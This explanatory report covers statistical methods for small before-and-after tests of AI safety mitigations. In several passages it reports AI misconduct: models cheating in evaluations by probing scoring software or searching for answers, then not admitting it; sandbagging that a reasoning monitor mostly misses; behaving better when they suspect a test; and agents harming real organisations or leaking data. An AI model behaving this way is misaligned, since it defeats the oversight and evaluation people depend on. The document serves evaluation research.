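Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ by running questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, 64 times each. For two models with web search, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. With two tasks run ten times each, these values would put the bound from a clean record between 43% and 70%. An evaluator who applies the simple upper bound to a whole family of tasks assumes that ρ is 0. The mathematical model by Bova and colleagues, in which repeating an unchanged test adds nothing, corresponds to a ρ of 1. The measurements support neither extreme, but none involved a hazardous task or a mitigated model. A mitigation that blocked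 some tasks completely and left others untouched would raise ρ.

A small test can't give a reliable estimate of ρ. On the 26 hardest GAIA questions, two runs per question gave an estimate of 0.43 for GPT-4o, while 64 runs gave 0.30. With few runs, the estimate is too high because each task's average still contains much of the noise between runs. If no run shows the capability, ρ can't be estimated at all, because there is no variance to split between tasks and runs. The evaluator therefore has to take ρ from earlier tests or fit a hierarchical model whose prior fills the same role.

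Tasks can also be related. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on industrial maintenance with questions built from a set of rules, about 45 questions to a rule. The correlation between questions from the same rule was close to 0.9, so the whole benchmark provided only as much information as 127 to 133 independent questions, about a fortieth of its size. Accounting for this correlation raised the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, too wide to separate the three leading models. Twenty hazardous tasks made from one template could also provide less information than twenty independent tasks.

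This correction is needed when someone generalises from the tested tasks to others like them, but not for a claim about one particular task. Repeated runs of one task are independent draws at that task's success rate, as long as no shared fault connects them, so twenty failures do support an upper bound of 13.9% on that rate. Much of the dispute about whether twenty runs are twenty pieces of evidence comes from disagreement about which of these claims the runs have to support. In its research on how long a cyber task AI models can complete, AISI calculates uncertainty bands by resampling both tasks and runs, which allows for generalising to similar tasks.

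### Misgraded runs

In a test of ten runs, one misgraded run moves the observed success rate by ten percentage points. If a scorer misses the only success, the result is recorded as 0 of 10 instead of 1 of 10, and the 95% upper bound on the success rate drops from 39.4% to 25.9%.

Having the same judge grade a run repeatedly can add little information. Many evaluators use another language model as the judge, and AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes studies in which such judges favoured longer answers and answers from models in their own family. Repetition doesn't remove a consistent bias. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings from the same judge were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Money is probably better spent on having a specialist read the few most important runs than on collecting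 more ratings from one judge. AISI recommends estimating the judge's bias alongside the model's performance, which requires human grades for comparison.

### Runs in which the model cheats

A run can also reach the goal in a way that the task was not meant to allow. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of the task or breaks its rules to take a shortcut. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* puts the sample at 475 runs for each of five models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

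| Model | Share of runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 runs) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If attempts to cheat occurred independently at these rates, a test of ten runs would have a 56% to 78% chance of containing at least one attempt. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used an automatic monitor that can miss cases. But many of the attempts may have failed. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results.

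Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't help either. In 87% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.7 cheated, it produced no reasoning for that action.

One of AISI's tasks was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake, and the model tried so persistently to get around it that it set off a security alert. A broken task can also make an ineffective mitigation appear to work, because every model fails the task every time. Evaluators can rule this out by showing that the unmitigated model solved the task at least once on the same set-up.

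Evaluators also have to decide how to count the cheating they find. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold.

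| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

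How cheating runs are counted also matters in a small test. Suppose a mitigated model fails without cheating in eight of ten runs and reaches the goal by cheating in the other two. If the cheating runs count as failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 25.9%. Leaving them out raises the bound to 31.2%, and counting them as successes raises it to 50.7%.

When a model cheats on a test for a dangerous capability, how to count the run depends on the shortcut it took. Copying the answer from the scoring program wouldn't help an attacker, because a real target has no scoring program. But breaking into a neighbouring system that the rules had placed off limits might work just as well outside the test, and counting every cheating run as a failure would hide that ability. Even when the shortcut would be useless to an attacker, the run doesn't show whether the model could have finished the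 task honestly, so it is closer to a missing result than to a failure. Dropping such runs can also bias the result, since a model may cheat mainly on the tasks it finds hardest. The safest report gives the number of cheating runs and the result under each way of counting them.

### How to spend twenty runs

For a claim about a whole kind of task, the formulas favour new tasks over repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues work through an example with 400 runs in which tasks differ much more than repeats do. A hundred tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with forty runs each. The following table applies the same reasoning to twenty runs, with ρ at 0.5:

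| Design | Effective number of runs | Approximate upper bound if all fail | Chance of seeing a success if the average rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 20 runs | 1.9 | 79% | 31% |
| 2 tasks, 10 runs each | 3.6 | 56% | 45% |
| 4 tasks, 5 runs each | 6.7 | 36% | 61% |
| 10 tasks, 2 runs each | 13.3 | 20% | 79% |
| 20 tasks, 1 run each | 20 | 13.9% | 88% |

The bounds apply to the average success rate over tasks of the same kind. The last column is based on the assumption that these rates follow a beta distribution. Spreading runs across tasks is also a better way to detect any surviving ability, since running twenty different tasks once each is nearly three times as likely to produce a success as running one task twenty times.

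If the concern is one specific task, such as an attack on a particular type of network, repeating that task is the better choice. A single failure puts an upper bound of only 95% on a task's success rate, so the design with twenty tasks leaves the rate on each one almost unknown and could easily miss a capability that survived on just one of them.

Ten tasks with two runs each are a reasonable compromise. The bound rises from 13.9% to about 20%, but the evaluator can see whether repeats of the same task agree, which is impossible with one run per task. If some runs succeed, the pairs also give a very rough estimate of ρ.

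Evaluators may not have twenty suitable tasks. Building a realistic hazardous task takes specialists, and the easiest tasks to add are often variants of existing ones, which brings back the problem of related questions. Evaluators also choose their tasks, so they do not have the random sample the formulas assume. Some of the budget must go to reading transcripts, because finding out that one of the first twenty runs was misgraded may be worth more than a twenty-first run.

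In the invented example, the developer ran the mitigated model twenty times, always on the same task. Another twenty runs of that task are worth making if the developer is worried about that exact task. To learn about the wider ability, the developer would do better to run the model once on each of twenty related tasks that the unmitigated model can do. A task that the unmitigated model also fails provides no evidence about the mitigation, and finding out which tasks it can do requires extra runs of the unmitigated model.

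## Comparing results before and after the mitigation

Running the unmitigated model also gives the developer a baseline for the later results. The comparison can support the claim that the success rate fell or the claim that it is now low enough. Specialists disagree about which one a developer has to prove. The rate can still be dangerously high after a large drop, and if it was always low, it can be acceptable even though the mitigation did nothing.

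### Testing for a fall

In the invented example, the model succeeded in 12 of 20 runs before the mitigation and 2 of 20 after it. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for samples this small, starts from the assumption that the mitigation did nothing. In that case the same 14 runs would have succeeded anyway, and only chance put 12 of them on the "before" side. The test works out how unlikely that is:

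1. There are about 23.2 billion ways to choose which 14 of the 40 runs succeed.
2. In 125,970 × 190 = 23,934,300 of them, 12 successes fall before the mitigation and 2 after it.
3. The more lopsided splits, 13 to 1 and 14 to 0, add 1,550,400 and 38,760 ways, for a total of 25,523,460.
4. Dividing this total by 23.2 billion gives 0.0011. Doubling it, to include equally lopsided splits in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.002.

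The success rate fell by 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 21 to 70 points (Newcombe's method). A fall this large would be very rare if the mitigation had no effect, but the two successes after the mitigation mean that the model still has the ability.

A model can keep an ability even when its score falls on a large sample of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told models to do badly on purpose on 400 questions about hazardous knowledge. The instruction removed no knowledge, but accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%, far too much to be chance.

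With fewer runs, a fall is harder to establish. If the model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs before the mitigation and 0 of 10 after it, the chance that all three successes would land on the "before" side is 120/1,140, and doubling it gives a p-value of 0.21. The same calculation for other results shows how strong the first ten runs have to be:

| Successes in ten runs before | p-value if none of ten runs succeeds after |
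|---|---|
| 3 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 0.011 |

At the conventional 5% level, zero successes after the mitigation count as a fall only if the model succeeded at least five times before it. A one-sided test, which doesn't double the p-value, would require only four. Using a one-sided test is defensible if the developer chose it in advance and doesn't need to detect whether the mitigation made things worse.

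The upper bound on the mitigated model's success rate is 25.9% in every row. More successes before the mitigation are better evidence that it had an effect, but they don't make the remaining rate lower. A p-value of 0.21 doesn't show that the mitigation failed, since a mitigation that cut the rate from 30% to zero would often produce that p-value.

### What small comparisons miss and exaggerate

The power of a comparison is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Suppose the true success rate is p₁ before the mitigation and p₂ after it, with an average of m. The usual formula for the number of runs needed on each side is

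n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a fall from 30% to 10%, the formula gives (1.109 + 0.460)²/0.04, or about 62 runs a side. Fisher's test is conservative and needs somewhat more:

| True fall | Runs per side, usual formula | Runs per side, allowing for Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|
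| 60% to 10% | 14 | 17 |
| 60% to 30% | 42 | 49 |
| 30% to 10% | 62 | 72 |
| 10% to 1% | 100 | 121 |
| 30% to 20% | 294 | 313 |

With ten runs before the mitigation and ten after, a developer would detect the fall from 30% to 10% only about 6% of the time. Any significant result would also overstate the fall, because an observed fall must be at least 50 points to reach significance, two and a half times the true fall of 20 points. The falls that reach significance would average about 55 points.

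*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) is an early statement of this problem for language models. In its example, 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A survey of 100 people would find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 would find one only about 30% of the time. When the smaller survey does find a significant preference, it overstates the size of that preference more than the larger survey would. Statisticians call this overstatement a Type M (magnitude) error, and they call a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error.

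Card and colleagues found the same weakness in real benchmarks. One popular test had 147 items, enough to reliably detect an improvement of about 5.3 points, but the papers they surveyed claimed improvements averaging 1.7 points on it. Mitigation results can be distorted in the same way if a developer tries several mitigations and publishes the first one that shows a significant fall in score.

Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation before collecting any data. The evaluator picks plausible success rates, simulates thousands of data sets, applies the planned test to each, and counts how often the test detects the difference. The simulations in their paper take minutes on a laptop. An evaluator could also include tasks of unequal difficulty, which the formula above does not account for.

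### Pairing by task

When both versions attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task, so differences in difficulty no longer obscure the effect of the mitigation. Card and colleagues describe McNemar's test as the standard method for such paired results. It uses only the tasks that one version completed and the other failed. If the mitigation did nothing, the two versions were equally likely to be the one that completed each of those tasks.

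In a hypothetical example, a developer runs a model once on each of 20 tasks before the mitigation and once on each after it. The model solves eight tasks before and two after. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use the pairing of results by task, gives a p-value of 0.065. If the two tasks it still solves are among the original eight, six tasks changed from success to failure and none changed the other way. If the mitigation had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and all six would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)^6, so the p-value is 0.031. If the model had failed those two tasks before the mitigation, eight tasks changed from success to failure and two from failure to success, and the p-value is 0.11. In that case, the developer would also want to know why the mitigated model solved tasks that the unmitigated model had failed.

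Published totals often don't show which targets were broken into both times. In an internal OpenAI test with 22 software targets, GPT-6 Astra broke into ten and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, into one. These are two different models, but the calculation is the same for one model before and after a mitigation. Sol's one success was in a category where Astra broke into four of five targets. If Astra also broke into the target Sol did, the p-value is 0.004, and if it didn't, 0.012. The difference is clear either way, but in a closer comparison the missing information could change the conclusion.

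Repeated runs of one task can't be naturally paired, since nothing links the third run before a mitigation to the third run after it. If there are several tasks with several runs of each, the evaluator can shuffle the "before" and "after" labels within each task many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

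Developers sometimes want to show that a mitigated model is no more dangerous than a harmless one, such as an older model that never had the ability. Finding no significant difference between the two in a few runs doesn't show this. Suppose the harmless model fails a hazardous task in all ten runs and the mitigated model succeeds in four of ten. The p-value is 0.087, so the difference isn't significant. Compared with the same ten failures, a mitigated model with a true success rate of 30% would show no significant difference about 85% of the time.

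Smaller tests are even easier to pass. With three runs each, the most extreme possible result, three successes against none, has a p-value of 0.10, so no outcome could count as a significant difference.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the true difference in success rates is at least as large as a margin the developer fixed beforehand. This margin is the largest difference that would be acceptable. The test rejects the assumption only if the results would be improbable under it. A full equivalence test runs a one-sided test in each direction. A safety claim usually needs only one of them, because it doesn't matter if the mitigated model is less capable than the harmless one. Statisticians call the one-directional version a non-inferiority test.

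Ten runs of each model with no successes are weak evidence that the mitigated model succeeds little more often than the harmless one. The harmless model's success rate could be zero and the mitigated model's as high as 25.9%, so these runs can't establish a margin below about 26 points. If both models truly succeed 5% of the time, showing that the mitigated model's rate is at most 10 points higher takes about 59 runs per model for 80% power. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples this to about 235. If the developer already knows that the harmless model never succeeds, they can skip its runs and test the mitigated model's rate against a threshold.

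The margin should depend on the harm and on how often an attacker can retry. The developer also has to set it before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterward can make almost any result look equivalent.

### Who has to prove what

The choice of test determines who has the burden of proof. A test for a fall in scores starts from the assumption that the mitigation did nothing, so the developer has to show that it worked. A test for a difference from a harmless model starts from the assumption that there is no difference, so anyone who suspects danger has to show one. An equivalence test puts the burden back on the developer.

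The case for putting it there depends on how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing a dangerous model is far worse than holding back a safe one, as in Kaur's example, the test should make missed dangers rarer than false alarms. When the starting assumption is "no difference", the conventional 5% level and 80% power do the opposite, allowing a false alarm 5% of the time and a missed danger 20% of the time. Reversing the starting assumption reverses these rates, so a model exactly at the margin passes only 5% of the time.

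Holding back a model also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that the company's cyber filters block some harmless requests because the company chose a wide safety margin. A developer with only ten runs can't prove safety to a strict standard even if the model is harmless. Someone who thinks the likely harm is modest could reasonably accept a less strict standard. But the developer should argue openly that the drawbacks of holding back the model outweigh the risk, instead of relying on a non-significant result.

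### Two checkpoints on one network range

Two published ten-run results show how little such comparisons can settle. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated 32-step attack built by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in training, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at the same attack. These results compare two versions of a model and do not involve a mitigation.

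The success rate appears to have doubled, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.37, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a 12 percentage point fall to a 60 percentage point rise. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 49 with Fisher's test.

The earlier checkpoint never completed a second simulated network, called Cooling Tower, while the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Those three successes show that the newer checkpoint can complete the attack. It is less certain how much better it is than the earlier one, partly because AISI did not state how many attempts the earlier one had. If it also had ten, a test that compares the checkpoints within each network and then combines the results gives a p-value of about 0.07. AISI also had results from many shorter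 tasks, so its conclusion that the newer checkpoint was stronger doesn't depend on these counts alone.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier checkpoint. The p-value is 1, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −36 to +36 percentage points. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes that checkpoint as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. That may well be right, but two scores of 3 out of 10 are very weak evidence for it.

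### Before-and-after results in system cards

Developers publish their own comparisons in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are nearly ideal for such a comparison because they have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits for the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic reports no cyber results for Fable 5.1, the version for general use. It explains that the filters "consistently fire" in these tests and that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then usually answers instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1's performance is "nearly identical" to Opus 4.8's.

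This claim of equality comes without a count or a margin. The comparison model isn't harmless either. According to the AI security company NeuralTrust, Opus 4.8 produced 22 full exploits in 250 trials of the Firefox test, or 8.8%. If Fable 5.1 had been run and had also produced 22 in 250 trials, the result would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, a rate more than about 4 percentage points above Opus 4.8's, assuming all trials were independent. The actual limit would probably be higher, because the 250 trials come from only 50 types of crash.

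Anthropic instead bases its argument on how the system works. If the filters send every hazardous request to Opus 4.8, the two products should perform alike, and no statistical test is necessary. The claim then depends on how often the filters trigger, and reporting that count would have made it much easier to check. Someone who gets past the filters reaches the model that succeeded in 98% of trials. Anthropic considers getting past them extremely difficult but possible.

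OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the safety-trained model scored 63.3% (38 of 60 questions) on a test of practical biological know-how. OpenAI also calculated an adjusted score that counted every refusal and evasive answer as a success, which came to 90% (54 questions). Only the adjusted score is above the company's 80% threshold. It probably overstates the model's ability, since the model might have got some of the 16 refused or evaded questions wrong had it tried, but using it means that anyone who claims the model is safe has to prove it. The nonprofit SecureBio, which tested the model separately, leaves refused questions out. On OpenAI's test, that method would give roughly 38 of 44, or 86%.

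For some of its more advanced biology tests, OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version of the model:

| Test | Safety-trained | Helpful-only | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein function | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Virus entry into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Virus evolution (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI describes the data sets in detail but does not report how many repeated runs these scores are based on. The safety-trained model did slightly better on the first test and slightly worse on the other two. The differences could be noise, or the helpful-only version could be a somewhat weaker model in other respects. This matters little for OpenAI's purpose, which was only to show that both versions were short of the threshold, but the same scores would be poor evidence about what the safety training changed.

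### The proposal to publish both results

In 2025, Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI proposed that AI companies report results from both before and after mitigation, which they had found companies rarely did. OpenAI had published both for its o1 model, but Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude without saying how often they refused, and Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the mitigated model. Meta had described some cybersecurity tests of Llama as "without guardrails", although the model still refused some requests.

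The two results together give four possibilities, which call for different responses:

| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found before mitigation** | Probably safe to release, even as downloadable weights | Possibly safe now, but later models need better mitigations |
| **Dangerous ability found before mitigation** | Possibly safe behind a restricted interface, with well-protected weights | Needs stronger mitigations before any release |

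*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) includes a case study comparing four models' knowledge of hazardous chemistry with their compliance. It used limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and described both as arbitrary. GPT-4o exceeded both limits, OpenAI's o1 exceeded only the knowledge limit, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (55% for knowledge) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (45%) exceeded neither. These classifications depend heavily on the limits chosen. If the knowledge limit were 80%, all four models would count as lacking the dangerous capability. Because both measurements came from the released models, the study illustrates the proposal but does not measure how far results fell after mitigation.

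The main objection to comparing results before and after mitigation is that a developer can make the case for release with one good result, by showing either that the unmitigated model lacks the ability or that the mitigated one reliably refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also guide strategy, by showing whether the safeguards will hold for more capable models and what would happen if someone got around them. The objection is reasonable for a single release decision, which depends on whether the risk is now low enough, but learning whether a mitigation works requires both results.

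One of their recommendations would make that harder for outsiders. They would accept, at a minimum, telling the public whether each version crossed a threshold, with details going to government bodies where secrecy is necessary. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model scores 6 of 10 before the mitigation and 4 of 10 after it. The company could truthfully report that the model was above the threshold before and below it after, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.66, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Publishing the number of runs and successes for each version would prevent this misreading and reveal little about the tests.

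### Arguing that a model is incapable

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The argument concerns the level of the ability, so it needs no earlier result for comparison, and the burden of proof is on the developer. It has three steps:

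1. The developer divides the overall risk into specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and concentrates on the easiest ones.
2. For each scenario, the developer chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack, and justifies them with expert opinion or human trials.
3. The developer selects evaluations for those tasks and explains why they are sufficient, including why the model was neither poorly elicited nor underperforming on purpose.

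AISI considers this a good argument for models with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence in it should fall as results approach the threshold. Near the threshold, small doubts begin to matter about whether the tasks represent the real risk, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is hiding some of its ability. For more capable systems, AISI expects developers to need further arguments, such as evidence that safeguards prevent misuse. The template does not specify what the thresholds should be.

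The concern that a model may be hiding its ability has become more serious since AISI published the template. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on the hazardous-knowledge questions and avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this without being told to. The result shows that the model can underperform undetected when instructed, but isn't evidence that it does so in ordinary tests.

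Concentrating on the easiest scenarios also saves runs, because a model that fails those will very likely fail harder ones. That inference is safer for a model that never had the ability than for one that lost it through a mitigation, because unlearning or refusal training may target well-known, simple tasks and leave a more obscure, difficult one untouched. Even without a mitigation, the order of difficulty is unreliable. AISI notes that AI models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. A developer using the template for a mitigated model should therefore include a few of the harder tasks that the unmitigated version could do.

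## What happens when results are split by condition

A before-and-after comparison usually gives one success rate for each version of the model, averaged over all test conditions. In the invented example, the mitigated model succeeded in 2 of 20 runs, both with the tenfold step budget. Some specialists would report the two budgets separately, because an average can hide the one condition in which a mitigation fails. Others distrust such splits, because small groups differ by chance and an analyst who divides the runs in enough ways will find a pattern.

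### What an average can hide

In a hypothetical test, a developer runs a mitigated model ten times under each of ten conditions, and the model fails in all 100 runs. The 95% upper bound is just under 3% for the average success rate but 25.9% for any single condition. If the mitigation had removed the capability in nine conditions and left a 25% success rate in the tenth, the average would be 2.5%, and the developer would still see 100 failures about 6% of the time.

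Write w_c for the share of runs made under condition c, and p_c for the success rate there. Then

pooled rate = the sum of w_c × p_c over all conditions

A condition's rate can be at most the pooled rate divided by that condition's share of the runs. If the pooled rate is 3%, a condition with half the runs can have a rate of up to 6%, and one with a tenth of the runs can have a rate of up to 30%. A condition with 3% of the runs or fewer can have a rate as high as 100%.

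The share of runs in each condition is set by the test and may differ considerably from how people use the model. Suppose the mitigated model's true success rates are 0% at the standard budget and 20% at the tenfold one. A test with equal numbers of runs at each budget will average 10%. If 95% of ordinary attempts stay within the standard budget and the rest use the tenfold one, the average in ordinary use is 1%, but an attacker who always uses the larger budget succeeds 20% of the time. To estimate accidental or casual harm, the developer should weight the conditions by how common they are in use, but for deliberate misuse, the success rate in the worst condition is a better guide.

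OpenAI published overall and per-category rates of harmful outcomes for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated office software, where a model could leak data or make unapproved payments. The mitigation was a written policy telling the model when to ask the user for confirmation. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. Unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, but data leaks fell only from 14.1% to 8.8%, which made them the most common problem. Deciding what to fix next therefore requires the rates by category. GPT-6 Astra's overall rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, while its data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. OpenAI gives no run counts for these rates, so readers can't tell whether changes this small are just noise.

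An average over several models can be just as uninformative. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests because of an incident in July. It had run one challenge 122 times across several models, and agents acted against real people or organisations in ten of those runs, a pooled rate of 8.2%. If one model had made 30 of the runs and accounted for all ten cases, its rate would be 33% and every other model's would be zero.

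### What splitting costs

Dividing 20 clean runs equally between two conditions raises the upper bound from 13.9% to 25.9% in each condition. Keeping the 13.9% bound in every condition takes 40 clean runs for two conditions and 200 for ten.

Small groups also differ by chance. In the invented example, if the budget had no effect and two of the 20 runs succeeded, both successes would fall in the same half 47% of the time.

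The risk of finding a false pattern grows with the number of splits. Suppose four of 20 runs succeed, and an analyst divides the runs into equal halves by some feature that has no effect, such as the server they ran on. All four successes fall in one half about 9% of the time. An analyst who tries ten such features has about a 60% chance of finding at least one that puts all four successes in one half, and can probably think of a reason for it afterwards. Statistical corrections reduce this risk, but they also make a real difference harder to confirm.

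Supporters of splitting can answer that a false alarm only means doing a few more runs, while a missed weakness may reach the public. That is a good reason to look at each condition and rerun the suspicious ones, but it doesn't justify announcing that the mitigation fails in one condition and works in another. Publishing the counts for each condition is harmless, since readers can add them up, but it is a mistake to treat a difference between two small groups of runs as a finding.

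The case for a split is also stronger if the evaluator planned it before seeing the results. For example, an evaluator might expect larger budgets to matter and assign ten runs to each budget to test this. If the evaluator notices the budget only after seeing which runs succeeded, the split is weaker evidence, because they could have picked whichever condition happened to match the successes.

### Conditions that emerge during a run

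The evaluator sets some conditions before a run begins, such as the step budget, the tools, or the language of the instructions. Other conditions arise only during the run. For example, the model may write that the run could be a test, refuse part of the task, or trigger a filter.

Evaluators can set a condition by accident. According to Mathur, a configuration error on AISI's Zero Energy network started both Astra models further inside the simulated company than AISI had intended. The models' perfect records therefore apply to an attacker who already has a foothold. AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately. This split is useful because the evaluator decides which runs belong to which group.

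When a condition emerges during the run, the model's own behaviour decides. In the following invented example, a developer makes 20 runs before a mitigation and 20 after it, then groups them by whether the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test:

| Invented results | No stated suspicion | Stated suspicion | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mitigation | 9 of 15 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
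| After mitigation | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 15 (0%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

The overall success rate falls by 30 percentage points, although neither group's rate changes. Before the mitigation, the model showed no suspicion in three quarters of the runs, so the overall rate was 0.75 × 60% = 45%. After it, the model showed no suspicion in only a quarter of them, so the overall rate was 0.25 × 60% = 15%. The mitigation seems to have made the model more likely to recognise a test, or at least to mention it, without changing what it does when it suspects nothing. If real users' requests rarely look like tests, the success rate in use could still be close to 60%.

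This is related to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group reverses when the groups are combined. With a small change, the table would show the full paradox. If the mitigated model had succeeded in 4 of 5 unsuspecting runs and 1 of 15 suspecting runs, the success rates in both groups would have risen, to 80% and 7%, while the overall rate still fell from 45% to 25%.

The best-known medical example is a 1986 comparison of kidney-stone treatments by Charig and colleagues. Keyhole surgery succeeded in 83% of patients and open surgery in 78%. But open surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Keyhole surgery had the higher overall success rate because most of its patients had small stones, which are easier to treat. A stone's size is fixed before anyone chooses a treatment, so it makes sense to compare patients with similar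 stones and disregard the overall rates.

The same lesson may not apply to the invented table, because the mitigation can itself cause a model's suspicion, whereas the kidney stones were there before treatment. The split results therefore don't establish that the mitigation did nothing.

### Why comparing such groups can mislead

The 15 unsuspecting runs before the mitigation and the five after it may not be comparable. For example, the mitigated model might stay unsuspecting only on the easiest tasks, where the unmitigated model had succeeded nearly every time. The success rate across unsuspecting runs would then stay at 60% even though the rate on those easy tasks had fallen.

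The comparison provides little evidence about whether the success rate changed. If the mitigation only ever adds suspicion and the two sets of runs are otherwise alike, about five of the 15 unsuspecting runs before the mitigation would have stayed unsuspecting after it. The 15 runs include nine successes and six failures, so those five could all have been successes or all have been failures. The earlier success rate for comparable runs could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%, and the later 60% could be a fall, a rise or no change. Even without this problem, the exact 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 5 runs is 15% to 95%.

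The comparison of totals doesn't have this weakness, because the model's behaviour doesn't affect which runs are counted. The fall from 45% to 15% is a fair estimate of the mitigation's effect in this test, although with 20 runs on each side the p-value is 0.08. The totals can't show whether the fall would carry over to use outside the test.

OpenAI acknowledges a similar difficulty with one of its measures for GPT-6 Astra. The measure is the share of well-behaved runs in which reasoning about oversight seemed to lead to the good behaviour. The proportion of runs that are well-behaved changes during training, so the measure covers a different set of runs at each stage. For example, if such reasoning seemed to lead to the good behaviour in 4 of 40 well-behaved runs early in training and 8 of 80 later, the measure would be 10% both times, even though the number of doubtful runs had doubled.

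One partial remedy is to compare both versions on the same tasks and exclude any task on which either version mentioned being evaluated. OpenAI did this when it replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's, or 53% fewer for Astra. References to being evaluated appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of cases and in Sol's in 2.8%, so Astra may have behaved better because it noticed the test more often. On tasks where neither model's reasoning contained such a reference, Astra had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

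The result makes stated suspicion an unlikely explanation for the difference. Both models were also compared on the same tasks, so the difference can't come from one of them having an easier set. But the models' behaviour helped determine which tasks remained, and a model can suspect that it is being tested without writing it down.

A model may say it suspects a simulation without that suspicion being the reason for what it does. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, report that Astra once called a file's digital fingerprint fake, saying it had 63 characters when it had 64. They consider it possible that the model was citing the artificial setting to justify what it was doing. Their software also missed some of Astra's statements about simulation when it analysed whole transcripts, so an evaluator could easily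 put a run in the wrong group.

### Setting the condition by experiment

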